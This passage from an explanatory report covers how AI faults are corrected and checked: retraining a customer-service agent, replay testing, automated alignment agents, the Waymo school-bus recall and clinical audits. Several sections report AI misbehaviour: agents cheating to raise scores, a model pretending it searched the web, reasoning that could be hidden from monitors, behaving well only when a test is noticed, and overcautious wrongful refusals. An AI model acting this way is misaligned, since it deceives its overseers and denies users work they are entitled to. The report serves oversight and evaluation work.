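The company starts with the conversations that reviewers have confirmed as improper disclosures. It also needs conversations in which the agent was right to share a relative's order, because a model trained only on improper disclosures may learn to always refuse. The most useful of these closely resemble the improper disclosures, such as one in which a customer with the same surname really is the account holder's daughter.

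Next, someone has to remove the personal data. Models can memorise parts of their training data and repeat them later, so training on a real leaked address could cause another leak. But blanking out every name would ruin the example, which depends on the surnames matching. It is better to replace real names and addresses with made-up ones, consistently within each conversation.

Reviewers then write down what the agent should have done, such as asking for the order number or passing the customer to a member of staff. "Don't reveal the address" isn't enough, because the agent still has to say something. Two reviewers should label some of the same conversations separately. If they often disagree, the company's rule is unclear and the model will learn from contradictory examples.

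The company has to keep some of these conversations for testing, and it should split them by incident rather than at random. Suppose each of 40 incidents produced 15 nearly identical conversations, for 600 in total. If the company puts a random 20% in the test set, almost every test conversation will have a near-copy in the training set, because the chance that all 14 of its near-copies also land in the test set is about 0.2¹⁴. The model could then pass the test from memory. Using 32 whole incidents for training and the other eight for testing avoids this. That leaves 120 test conversations, but they come from only eight incidents, so the result is less certain than it would be with 120 unrelated conversations.

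Finally, engineers mix the 480 training conversations with ordinary ones, perhaps 20,000 of them. The model may become overcautious or lose other abilities if there are too few ordinary conversations, and the correction may have little effect if there are too many, so engineers usually have to try several proportions and compare the results.

### Examples, pairs and rewards

The simplest kind of training data is a supervised example, which pairs a customer's question with the reply the agent should have given. Training makes that reply more likely. This works well when reviewers can write a clearly correct answer, but it doesn't show the model what to avoid.

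A preference pair contains a better and a worse reply to the same question. Logs are a natural source, because they already hold the bad reply and a reviewer only has to supply a good one. Pairs also suit qualities such as tact, which people find easier to compare than to define. A common method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(better) / π₀(better)) − log(π(worse) / π₀(worse)) ] )

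Here π is the probability the model being trained assigns to a reply, and π₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the original. The loss falls when the better reply gains probability relative to the worse one.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts whole tasks, so changing the reward is a good way to correct faults that build up over many steps, such as a series of searches that ends in the wrong account. It also suits faults that the old reward caused. For example, users' thumbs-up ratings helped cause ChatGPT's sycophancy. Changing the reward is probably the riskiest of the three methods, because the model may find an unintended way to score well.

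### What to pay for one disclosure prevented

Suppose the retraining prevents 90 of the 100 disclosures but also makes the agent more cautious, so wrongful refusals rise from 1% of conversations to 3%.

| | Old model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosures a month | 100 | 10 |
| Wrongful refusals a month | 100,000 | 300,000 |

The company turns away 200,000 more customers a month who are entitled to what they asked for, or about 2,200 for each disclosure it prevents. No test can determine whether this is a good trade, so somebody has to judge how bad a disclosure is compared with a refusal.

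If an average disclosure does $500 of harm, the retraining prevents $45,000 of harm a month, so it is worthwhile only if a wrongful refusal costs less than about 23 cents. A wrongful refusal probably costs more than that. If each refused customer phones the company and takes up $3 of staff time, the refusals cost $600,000 a month.

The $500 average could be badly wrong, though. Most leaked addresses do little harm, but one that reaches a violent former partner could get someone killed. If one disclosure in 1,000 led to harm that the company values at $10 million, the average would rise to $10,500 and the retraining would prevent $945,000 of harm a month. The decision therefore depends on a rare event whose frequency the company can only guess. The neighbour whose address leaks also bears the harm without gaining anything from the agent's helpfulness to others, and data-protection law may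 not let the company treat disclosures as an ordinary business cost.

A reward forces the same judgement, because its designers have to choose the penalties. Let *D* be the penalty for a disclosure, *r* the penalty for a wrongful refusal, and *p* the probability that answering would disclose something. A model that minimises its expected penalty refuses when:

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*r*, or *p* > *r* / (*r* + *D*)

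With penalties of $3 and $500, the model should refuse once the risk passes 0.6%. Raising the $500 penalty to $10,500 lowers that threshold to about 0.03%. If engineers pick these penalties without asking anyone, they are making a decision that belongs to the company.

The company may be able to avoid much of this trade-off by using the retrained model for conversations that involve somebody else's account and the old one for the rest. Suppose there are only 200,000 such conversations a month. Even if the retrained model wrongly refused an extra 20% of them, it would add 40,000 refusals, or about 440 for each disclosure prevented.

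### Replaying real conversations before release

Regression tests take little effort and should reveal the extra refusals before they affect any customers. In 1,000 ordinary conversations, the old model would wrongly refuse about ten customers and the new one about 30. The tests have to use ordinary conversations, because a test set made only of past disclosures would show a large improvement and miss the extra refusals.

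Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way to forecast a model's misbehaviour using real traffic at OpenAI. Three of them had described an earlier version in December 2025. They take a past conversation with the identifying details removed, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and the counts serve as the forecast. After the release, the same graders check real conversations to see whether the forecast was right. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

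When a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions based on a set of prompts that had caused trouble in the past were right in only seven. For GPT-5.4, the researchers improved the method after the model's release, but they fixed their final forecasts before looking at the real results. Those forecasts were more accurate than assuming nothing would change in only 11 of 20 categories, and they were no better than that assumption on average.

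The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the real one, which engineers can partly fix.

Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as a test than traditional test conversations are. A detector classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of traditional test conversations. A retrained model is therefore less likely to behave well in a replay only because it has noticed the test.

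The difficulty with the invented agent is that each reply depends on what the lookup tool returns. Williams and colleagues faced this problem with about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents. They had another model imitate the tools' responses, then asked a judge model to pick the real session from each pair. The judge picked the imitation 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

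Replay won't help much with the disclosures, because 100,000 replayed conversations would contain about one disclosure. OpenAI itself rates targeted tests as better for rare but severe risks. The company needs both the eight incidents it kept back and a large replay of ordinary traffic.

It should then release the model in stages. If 1% of conversations go to the new model, about 3,300 customers use it each day. One day would be enough to see roughly 100 wrongful refusals instead of the expected 33. But the old model would have made only one disclosure in a whole month at 1%, so a month without any would be almost no evidence of a benefit. To measure the benefit, the company could give each model half of the traffic for a month and expect about 50 disclosures from the old one and five from the new. Because side effects of this size show up much sooner than the improvement, engineers need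 to keep the old model ready to take over, along with its prompt and tools.

### Evidence from sensitive conversations

OpenAI published results for one large correction of this kind in October 2025. After finding that ChatGPT sometimes responded badly to people in mental distress, it worked with more than 170 clinicians to define good responses, write examples and rate the model's answers. The update was made on 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

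According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), responses that fell short of the desired behaviour became 65% to 80% less common. This is the company's own estimate, measured against its August version of GPT-5. Clinicians separately compared more than 1,800 responses from the new model and the older GPT-4o. The results differ considerably:

| Subject | OpenAI's estimate of the reduction | Reduction found by clinicians | Compliance in automated tests |
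|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians' figures are the most independent of the three, though OpenAI chose the clinicians and published the results. They aren't directly comparable with the others, because they use a different earlier model and deliberately difficult conversations. Clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable. Given that disagreement, an automated grader's 97% score shows close agreement with OpenAI's written definitions, but not necessarily with clinical judgement.

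Besides retraining the model, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. Its self-harm estimate covers the period in which it introduced the new model along with other safeguards, so the estimate can't isolate the effect of training. The announcement also gives no figure for the opposite error, treating someone who is merely sad as if they were in crisis, which is the equivalent of the invented company's wrongful refusals. Still, all three kinds of measurement show improvement, so the update very likely helped.

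### Letting AI agents design the retraining

Much of retraining is trying a method, testing it and trying again. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that does this for failures such as sycophancy and political bias. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner went further by having agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tackle ten failures, including revealing personal information.

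Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 40% to 85% would have closed 75% of the gap. The researchers combined these shares using the geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving the model on one benchmark and ignoring another. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

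For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. So if a company has logs from only one type of incident, a model trained on them may improve only on that type.

The agents' methods also did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the researchers' ideas. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

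The check for side effects was fairly lenient. It used three tests, covering general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, and rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on a test lay entirely below the original model's interval. On a 500-question test where the original model scored 60%, the trained model could score 52% and still pass. A customer-service agent could pass all three tests and still refuse 3% of its customers, so a company would have to add its own refusal test.

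Other researchers are more cautious about handing this work to agents. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects in which agents sometimes cheated blatantly to raise a score, and people who read the agents' logs often got the wrong impression. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation shifts an agent's mistakes towards those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Chen and colleagues reduce this danger by relying on benchmarks instead of human impressions, which works only if the benchmarks measure the right thing. At the invented company, people should therefore choose the test incidents and write the labels, even if agents do the rest.

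### The training changes after the July breach

OpenAI is also retraining in response to the Hugging Face breach, and its technical report on the incident describes changes at several stages. In early training, OpenAI will add more material on unauthorised access and harm to third parties, and filter text written by other models more strictly. It will also change the rewards, set thresholds for stopping a run, and train agents to resist messages from unverified channels.

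The report gives no measured effect for any of these changes. The hundredfold drop in attacks on infrastructure came from the production prompt and software, and the model stayed the same.

Even a later comparison will be hard to interpret. Many of the methods were in development before the incident, so there is no clean baseline. OpenAI has also become better at finding this kind of behaviour in its records. If the old detector found 50 cases and a more sensitive one also finds 50, the true number may have fallen by half. OpenAI would have to run the same detector on old and new models to find out.

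### When the detector chooses the lessons

The hypothetical company trains on the disclosures its detector flagged, which aren't a fair sample of all 100. Suppose that in 60 of them the agent opens the wrong account, an obvious error that the detector catches 95% of the time. In the other 40, the agent reads an address from a list of search results, and the detector catches only 10%. The company then has 57 wrong-account cases to train on and four search-result cases.

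Suppose that training on these cuts obvious disclosures by 90% and the others by 10%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious disclosures | 60 | 6 |
| Other disclosures | 40 | 36 |
| All disclosures | 100 | 42 |
| Disclosures that the detector catches | 61 | about 9 |

After retraining, the number of cases the detector flags falls by 85%, but the true number falls by only 58%, so the alerts make the retraining look much more effective than it was. Adding cases from customer complaints and random samples to the training data would help, because those cases are found without the detector.

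Outside researchers often have to rely on conversations that users agreed to make public. OpenAI warns that these users may have withheld their more sensitive conversations, and that the way people use AI has changed since researchers collected the data. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from one public collection were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic.

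### When the model shapes its next training data

A retrained model also affects which cases the company sees next. If the agent refuses to discuss an order, the log usually won't show whether the customer was entitled to the information. The company keeps collecting examples of disclosures but few of wrongful refusals, so each round of training may push the agent further towards refusing. The same problem can occur in policing when software sends officers to the districts with the most recorded crime. The officers then record more crime there, and the software sends them back even if other districts have just as much crime.

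The company can break this loop by sending 1,000 randomly chosen refused customers a month to staff, who check what each was entitled to. It can use those records to measure how often the agent refuses wrongly and to add examples of those mistakes to the next round of training.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless feedback loop that led ChatGPT to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. The reward used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality unintentionally favoured answers that mentioned these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins at nearly 80 times the rate of other responses.

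The habit then spread to responses without that personality. OpenAI suspects that the model carried it over from the Nerdy training, and that reusing the model's own answers as training data strengthened it. In March, the company retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent's prompt.

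Mentions of goblins are harmless, but refusals could spread in the same way. If a company rewards its agent for being cautious about addresses, the agent may also become cautious about opening hours. The company should measure refusals on subjects that the training did not cover, and check whether any data for the next model came from the faulty model.

### Tests that wear out

A test loses its value once the company trains on it, because a high score may then show only that the model remembers the answers. Even without training on it, engineers can make a test less reliable by repeatedly using it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose they try 150 versions on the same 200 test cases, and every version has an 80% chance of passing each case. The best version would score about 87% by luck alone, so engineers who chose it and reported that score would be claiming an improvement that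 didn't exist.

Chen and colleagues guarded against this by using the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then testing the chosen method with Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations. They hadn't used Petri to select anything. The invented company could do much the same with incidents that happen after training ends. Once it has used those incidents to choose a model, it can move them into the training data and collect new ones.

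Monitors can also become less effective, because penalising what a monitor reads can teach a model to hide it. OpenAI therefore tries not to reward or penalise its models' chain of thought. In 2026, it found that it had accidentally done so during some of the reinforcement learning for recent models, when the automated graders that scored answers could also see the reasoning. OpenAI discovered this by scanning past training runs with a system it had built to detect such mistakes.

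OpenAI investigated the effects of accidentally grading its models' reasoning during training and asked Redwood Research to examine a draft of its findings. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that a grader with access to the reasoning was used in 1.5% of training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. This access made no easily measurable difference to the grader's scores, and a standard measure of how well monitors can read the model stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

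The reviewer mostly agreed that serious damage was unlikely, but thought the evidence removed only about 80% of the concern. He saw perhaps a 3% chance that a model had learned to stop mentioning something rare, such as a wish for power, because the training was so extensive that even an influence too weak to measure could have had that effect. OpenAI added several missing facts to its post in response to the review, which made its claims easier to check. Readers still have to trust the company on some points, because it didn't publish all of its evidence.

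### Approving a retraining in advance

If every retraining needs new approval, a company may leave a known fault in place because getting approval takes longer than fixing it. To avoid this problem in medical AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" when they apply to sell a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Changes outside the plan go through the usual review.

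US defence buyers have less guidance. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed a fictional AI project through the Pentagon's main process for acquiring software. They found that guidance was weak or missing on several matters specific to AI, including what should trigger retraining.

The invented company could write its own plan that lets engineers retrain the agent on newly confirmed incidents without asking for approval, provided that wrongful refusals stay below 1.2%, the model passes the tests from every earlier incident, and the release starts with 1% of traffic. The model that refuses 3% of customers would fall outside that plan, so the head of operations would have to decide whether 90 fewer disclosures justify 200,000 more refusals.

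## Checking that the correction worked

A company should close a finding only when evidence shows that the fault is gone. It may be inclined to close the finding too early, on the day the change ships, because that date is easy to identify and people want to move on.

Ordinary audit practice falls in between. University of Michigan Audit Services' *Reporting & Follow-Up* explains that the university's auditors check after an audit that managers have carried out the corrective actions they promised. Managers normally have six months to fix high-priority problems and a year for medium ones, and the auditors follow up every six months until everything is in place. This is stricter than taking a manager's word, but an auditor could confirm that the invented company had added an ownership check to its account search and still not know whether the disclosures had stopped.

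### Repeating the test that found the fault

A re-audit is a second audit by the same method. If the method changes too, nobody can tell whether a better result comes from the correction or from an easier test.

For the invented agent, engineers can put the same question to the repaired system 200 times, with the same two made-up neighbours, which might take an afternoon. Version 4.2 of the lookup tool opened the wrong account in 60 of 200 attempts, or 30%. If version 4.3 doesn't do so in any of its 200 attempts, they can be 95% confident that the fault now appears in fewer than about 1.5% of attempts in that situation.

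The engineers knew about this test when they wrote version 4.3, so the company also needs one they haven't seen. Suppose they had repaired the search by making it compare first names as well as surnames. The new search would pass the old test but fail when a father and son with the same name lived at the same address. Someone outside the team should write cases like this, all of which a proper ownership check would pass, and withhold them until the engineers have finished.

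### How long to wait for nothing to happen

Real customers get into situations that no tester imagines, so the company also has to watch live traffic. If *p* is the old rate of disclosures and *r* the share of them that the search catches, the number of conversations needed is:

*n* = −ln(0.05) / (*r* × *p*) ≈ 3 / (0.855 × 0.00001) ≈ 350,000

If nothing had changed, the chance of detecting no disclosures in 350,000 conversations would be 5%. To support a claim that the rate has fallen at least tenfold, the company replaces *p* with *p*/10, which makes the wait ten times longer.

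| Claim | Conversations without a detected disclosure | Time at 10 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| The rate has fallen | 350,000 | About a day |
| It has fallen at least tenfold | 3.5 million | 10 or 11 days |
| It has fallen at least a hundredfold | 35 million | Three and a half months |

The 85.5% recall comes from planted cases. If the search catches only half of real disclosures, every wait in the table becomes 1.7 times as long. A single detected disclosure also lengthens the wait, from 3.5 million conversations to about 5.5 million for the tenfold claim.

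A correction that cuts disclosures exactly tenfold will usually fail this test. It leaves ten disclosures a month, so the company should expect to detect about three in 3.5 million conversations and has only a 5% chance of detecting none. The test suits a repair that should make the fault impossible, like the ownership check. Retraining reduces a fault without removing it, so comparing monthly counts makes more sense there.

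The wait starts when the repaired system goes live, which was 20 August at the invented company. By 24 September, when the reviewer closed the incident, the agent had handled about 11.7 million more conversations. If the search detected no disclosures in them, the true rate is probably below one in 3.3 million conversations, though that could still mean three disclosures a month.

The time since a correction matters less than how often the fault has had a chance to occur. If most disclosures happen in December, when people order presents for relatives, a September without any is weak evidence that the correction worked.

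After closing the finding, the company has to watch for the fault to return, because a later version of the tool could drop the ownership check. It should run the 200-question test before every release and keep the daily check for mismatched accounts. If the fault returns, reviewers should reopen the old finding so the next investigator can see that the previous correction failed.

### Comparing with an uncorrected group

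Disclosures might also fall because fewer customers asked about parcels that month. An uncorrected group helps rule this out, since a change in traffic would affect both groups. But leaving a random half of customers on the faulty version for ten days would expose about 17 more neighbours, which is hard to justify once the company knows about the fault. If engineers have to deploy the repair in stages anyway, the customers still waiting for it can serve as the comparison group.

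Another option is to track a fault that the repair couldn't have affected, such as the agent making up discounts. If that fault drops by the same proportion as the repaired one in the same week, the detector has probably broken.

### The Gender Shades re-audit

A well-known 2018 re-audit used both a repeated test and a comparison group. The original audit, Gender Shades, measured how often commercial software misjudged the gender of people in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of photographs of members of parliament. Gender Shades publicly named three companies whose software made far more errors on darker-skinned women: IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++.

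All three released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) ran the same benchmark on the versions available in August 2018, and on products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered.

| Company | Overall error | Error for darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Microsoft and Megvii | Fell by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points | Fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points |
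| Amazon | 8.66% | 31.37% |
| Kairos | 6.60% | 22.50% |

An error rate that fell by 30.4 points must have started above 30%, so at least one of the named companies began with an error rate about as high as Amazon's still was in August 2018. This makes it harder to argue that all such software had simply improved in the meantime, and suggests that being named prompted the corrections.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Companies weren't randomly assigned to be named, so the named ones may have had more staff or already been working on the problem. Amazon and Kairos also have no earlier measurement, so their software might have improved just as much over the same months, from an even worse start, without the re-audit detecting it.

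The benchmark was also public by then. A company could have tuned its software to those photographs, or to posed portraits of politicians in general, and improved its score without improving as much on everyone else. Raji and Buolamwini needed the same photographs to make the two audits comparable, but a second, unpublished set would have shown whether the improvement carried over to other faces. I take the re-audit as strong evidence that the three products changed and moderate evidence that they got better in everyday use.

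In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year. These decisions were about who should have the technology, so they don't show whether the error rates changed.

### Waymo's cars and the school buses

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, released a correction to how its cars respond to stopped school buses in November 2025, and a year later regulators were still asking whether it had worked.

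According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault appeared with a software release of 20 August 2025. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, and the two together caused some cars to stop for a school bus and then drive on because the software determined that they were blocking it.

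The early stages of the process worked fairly well. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers noticed that such cases were increasing and found the cause. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. The fix reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo reports "successful validation" before the rollout but doesn't describe the tests.

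Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company said it had updated them. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter of 20 November from the Austin school district's lawyers, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since the rollout was still under way. That explanation doesn't apply to the 20th citation, which the district had recorded by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

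In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports two or three more violations after the test and a total of 24 by mid-January.

It isn't clear from these numbers whether the update helped. There were perhaps five school weeks between the letter and mid-January. At the old rate, the district would have expected seven or eight more violations in that time, and it had five. Even if nothing had changed, the chance of five or fewer would have been about one in four.

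The waiting-time calculation gives a better test. At 1.5 violations a week, two school weeks without one would have supported a claim that the rate had fallen, and 20 such weeks would have supported a claim that it had fallen tenfold. The district's cameras, which are on all 519 of its buses, would probably have caught most violations. Waymo had another violation within the first two weeks.

### The same violation by another route

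A violation on 12 January may have had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

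The November update was meant to stop cars from driving on because their software wrongly determined that they were in the way. In this case, a person gave the car a wrong answer, so Waymo may have removed the cause it found in October without stopping its cars from passing school buses. At that point, a company could close a finding defined by its cause, but not one defined by what happens on the road. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), took the second approach in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which covers passing a school bus at any time while its stop arm is extended.

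The regulator also asked for the information an outsider would need to check the fix: how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, the tests and criteria Waymo had used, and the date and version of every relevant change. The number of encounters matters because Waymo has claimed that the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Drivers in Austin pass stopped buses a little over 7,000 times a year. Waymo accounts for a tiny share of these violations, but also for a small share of traffic. Its safety chief mentioned "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026), which is too vague to calculate a rate for Austin.

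### What regulators know a year later

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and why incidents continued. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that a query is not a finding that the fix failed, and that the agency is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

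Without the total, "most" is hard to interpret. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix. If there were 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the next ten months, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70%. Still, if the correction had removed the fault, there should have been very few incidents after it.

Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. If that is right, it has gone roughly 20 school weeks without one, which is just enough to support a tenfold fall from Austin's old rate. The cars may well be much better now. But this is the company's own claim, and not every incident leads to a citation. The one Waymo's monitoring caught on 22 September didn't. Any improvement may also have come from changes made after the November update, which was already in every car when the winter violations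 occurred.

Waymo had good reason to ship the update quickly, as delaying a promising fix would have left cars driving past children. But the recall was formally complete as soon as it was filed on 10 December, because Waymo reported that it had already updated all 3,067 vehicles and that no further schedule was necessary. Waymo could have shipped the update and also kept its cars away from schools at the start and end of the day until it had evidence that the update worked. The district had asked for this, and told CBS News that Waymo refused. Putting safety drivers in some cars at those hours would have let Waymo collect the evidence with less risk.

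### Measuring the whole process

One case shows little about how well an organisation corrects its faults in general, so managers usually want a few numbers covering every finding. Each of these numbers can improve without the organisation fixing any faults.

| Measure | How to game it | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to correction | Start the clock late, stop it when the change ships, or leave out cases that are still open | The age of every open finding |
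| Share of findings closed | Close on shipment, or split an easy finding into five | The share of closed findings that pass a later check |
| Recurrence | Record a returning fault as a new one, or stop looking for it | The detector's recall, measured again after each change |
| Share of closures independently checked | Check the easy ones, or check only the paperwork | Who chose the cases and what the checker tested |

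The first measure depends heavily on which dates are chosen. The invented company could count from the faulty release or from the finding, and to the repair or to closure, so it could truthfully report a time to correction of 6, 41, 78 or 113 days. The six-day figure measures how fast its engineers work. None of the four measures how long customers were exposed, which was 72 days, from 3 June until the company suspended the search on 14 August.

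Independent checks make the share of closed findings more informative. Suppose the company closes 40 of its 50 findings in a year and reports a closure rate of 80%. An outside reviewer then picks 20 of the 40 at random, repeats the original tests, and finds that five of the faults are still there. If the rest are similar, the company has corrected about 30 of the 50, or 60%. Random selection is essential because a manager who chose the 20 could avoid the doubtful ones.

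Whether a fault has recurred depends on what counts as the same fault. Earlier in 2026, NHTSA acknowledged a Waymo recall for software that could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. The company restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered active construction zones, and Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports. These could count as two findings or as one that recurred. Counting them as one looks worse for the company, but it is probably more useful to whoever decides whether the next fix needs a different approach.

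The measures also conflict. Waiting for 3.5 million conversations adds at least ten days to the time to correction, so a manager whose bonus depends on speed has a reason to skip the wait. Someone other than that manager should decide when to close a finding.

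## What makes an organisation act on its audits

An organisation may not fix a fault even when an auditor has described it accurately. Nobody seems to have run trials of whether audits lead to change at AI companies, but medical researchers have run hundreds with clinicians. In a typical trial, someone compares doctors' work with a professional standard (the audit) and shows them the result (the feedback). Researchers then check whether these doctors improve more than others who got no feedback.

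### Small gains in hundreds of trials

*Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Jamtvedt and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 140 of these studies for Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence. Feedback typically raised the share of cases in which clinicians followed the recommended standard by 4.3 percentage points. Doctors who had been following a guideline for 60 patients in 100 would then follow it for about 64. The middle half of results ranged from 0.5 to 16 points. *No more ‘business as usual’ with audit and feedback interventions* points out that a quarter of the interventions had no effect or a negative one.

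The evidence that patients benefited was weaker. The median change was −0.4 points, almost zero, in six studies with yes-or-no patient outcomes, and 17% in five studies with continuous measures.

Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues published an update under the same title in March 2025, covering 292 studies. The median gain was 2.7 points, and at least a quarter of the outcomes didn't improve. The average, which gives larger studies more weight, was higher at 6.2 points, probably because some large gains raised it. The two reviews chose their studies and calculated their medians differently, so the lower median in the update doesn't show that feedback has become less effective.

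Both reviews also looked for features that went with larger gains.

| Feature | 2012 review | 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Low starting performance | Larger gains | Larger gains |
| Source of the feedback | Larger gains from a supervisor or colleague | Larger gains with a local champion the clinician knows |
| Repetition | Larger gains | Smaller gains |
| Targets and comparisons | Larger gains with explicit targets | Larger gains when compared with top peers or a benchmark, but not with the average |
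| Action plan | Larger gains | Larger gains, whether or not clinicians helped to write it |
| Results for each individual | Not examined | Larger gains than with results for a team |

The reversal on repetition is surprising, but it doesn't justify reporting each finding only once. Most of these patterns come from comparing different trials, and researchers may repeat their feedback because they expect a stubborn problem. The evidence is firmer for comparing clinicians with their peers and for designing feedback that helps them identify and act on the most important problems, because trials tested both directly.

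Feedback may be less reliable for getting people to stop doing something. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* pooled six studies of feedback meant to reduce low-value care. The feedback lowered the odds of such care by about 18%, but the evidence was weak, and the predicted effect in a new setting ranged from a 52% fall to a 40% rise. Many AI corrections are similar, because they require a team to withdraw or restrict something that works for most users.

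Even for clinicians, research hasn't found a dependable way to make audits lead to change. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science* notes that three Cochrane reviews in ten years all found small gains, while it remained uncertain when feedback helps most.

### What carries over to AI developers

A doctor can prescribe differently tomorrow without asking anyone, but has to remember the change with every patient. An engineer who learns that the invented company's lookup tool opens the wrong accounts may need a manager's approval, help from the database team and a new release, but the repair then works for every customer. The results of AI audits are therefore likely to be more all-or-nothing than a gain of three or four points.

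Clinical audits also depend on an agreed standard, which AI developers may not have. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims about this that an auditor could verify. Her objection is much weaker for a fault like the disclosures, since everyone agrees that the agent shouldn't give out a neighbour's address.

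The advice about action plans probably carries over best. A finding such as "Account lookup presents an elevated privacy risk" gives a team no specific action to take. An auditor would help more by reporting that version 4.2 opened the wrong account in 60 of 200 tests, that the lookup team should add an ownership check by 20 August, and that a reviewer will then repeat the tests.

The team may also need help acting on an audit. *Exploring the content and delivery of feedback facilitation co-interventions* describes trials in which clinicians got training in using feedback, or help setting goals and making plans. An AI auditor could similarly spend a day with the engineers who have to make the repair.

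### What practitioners say gets in the way

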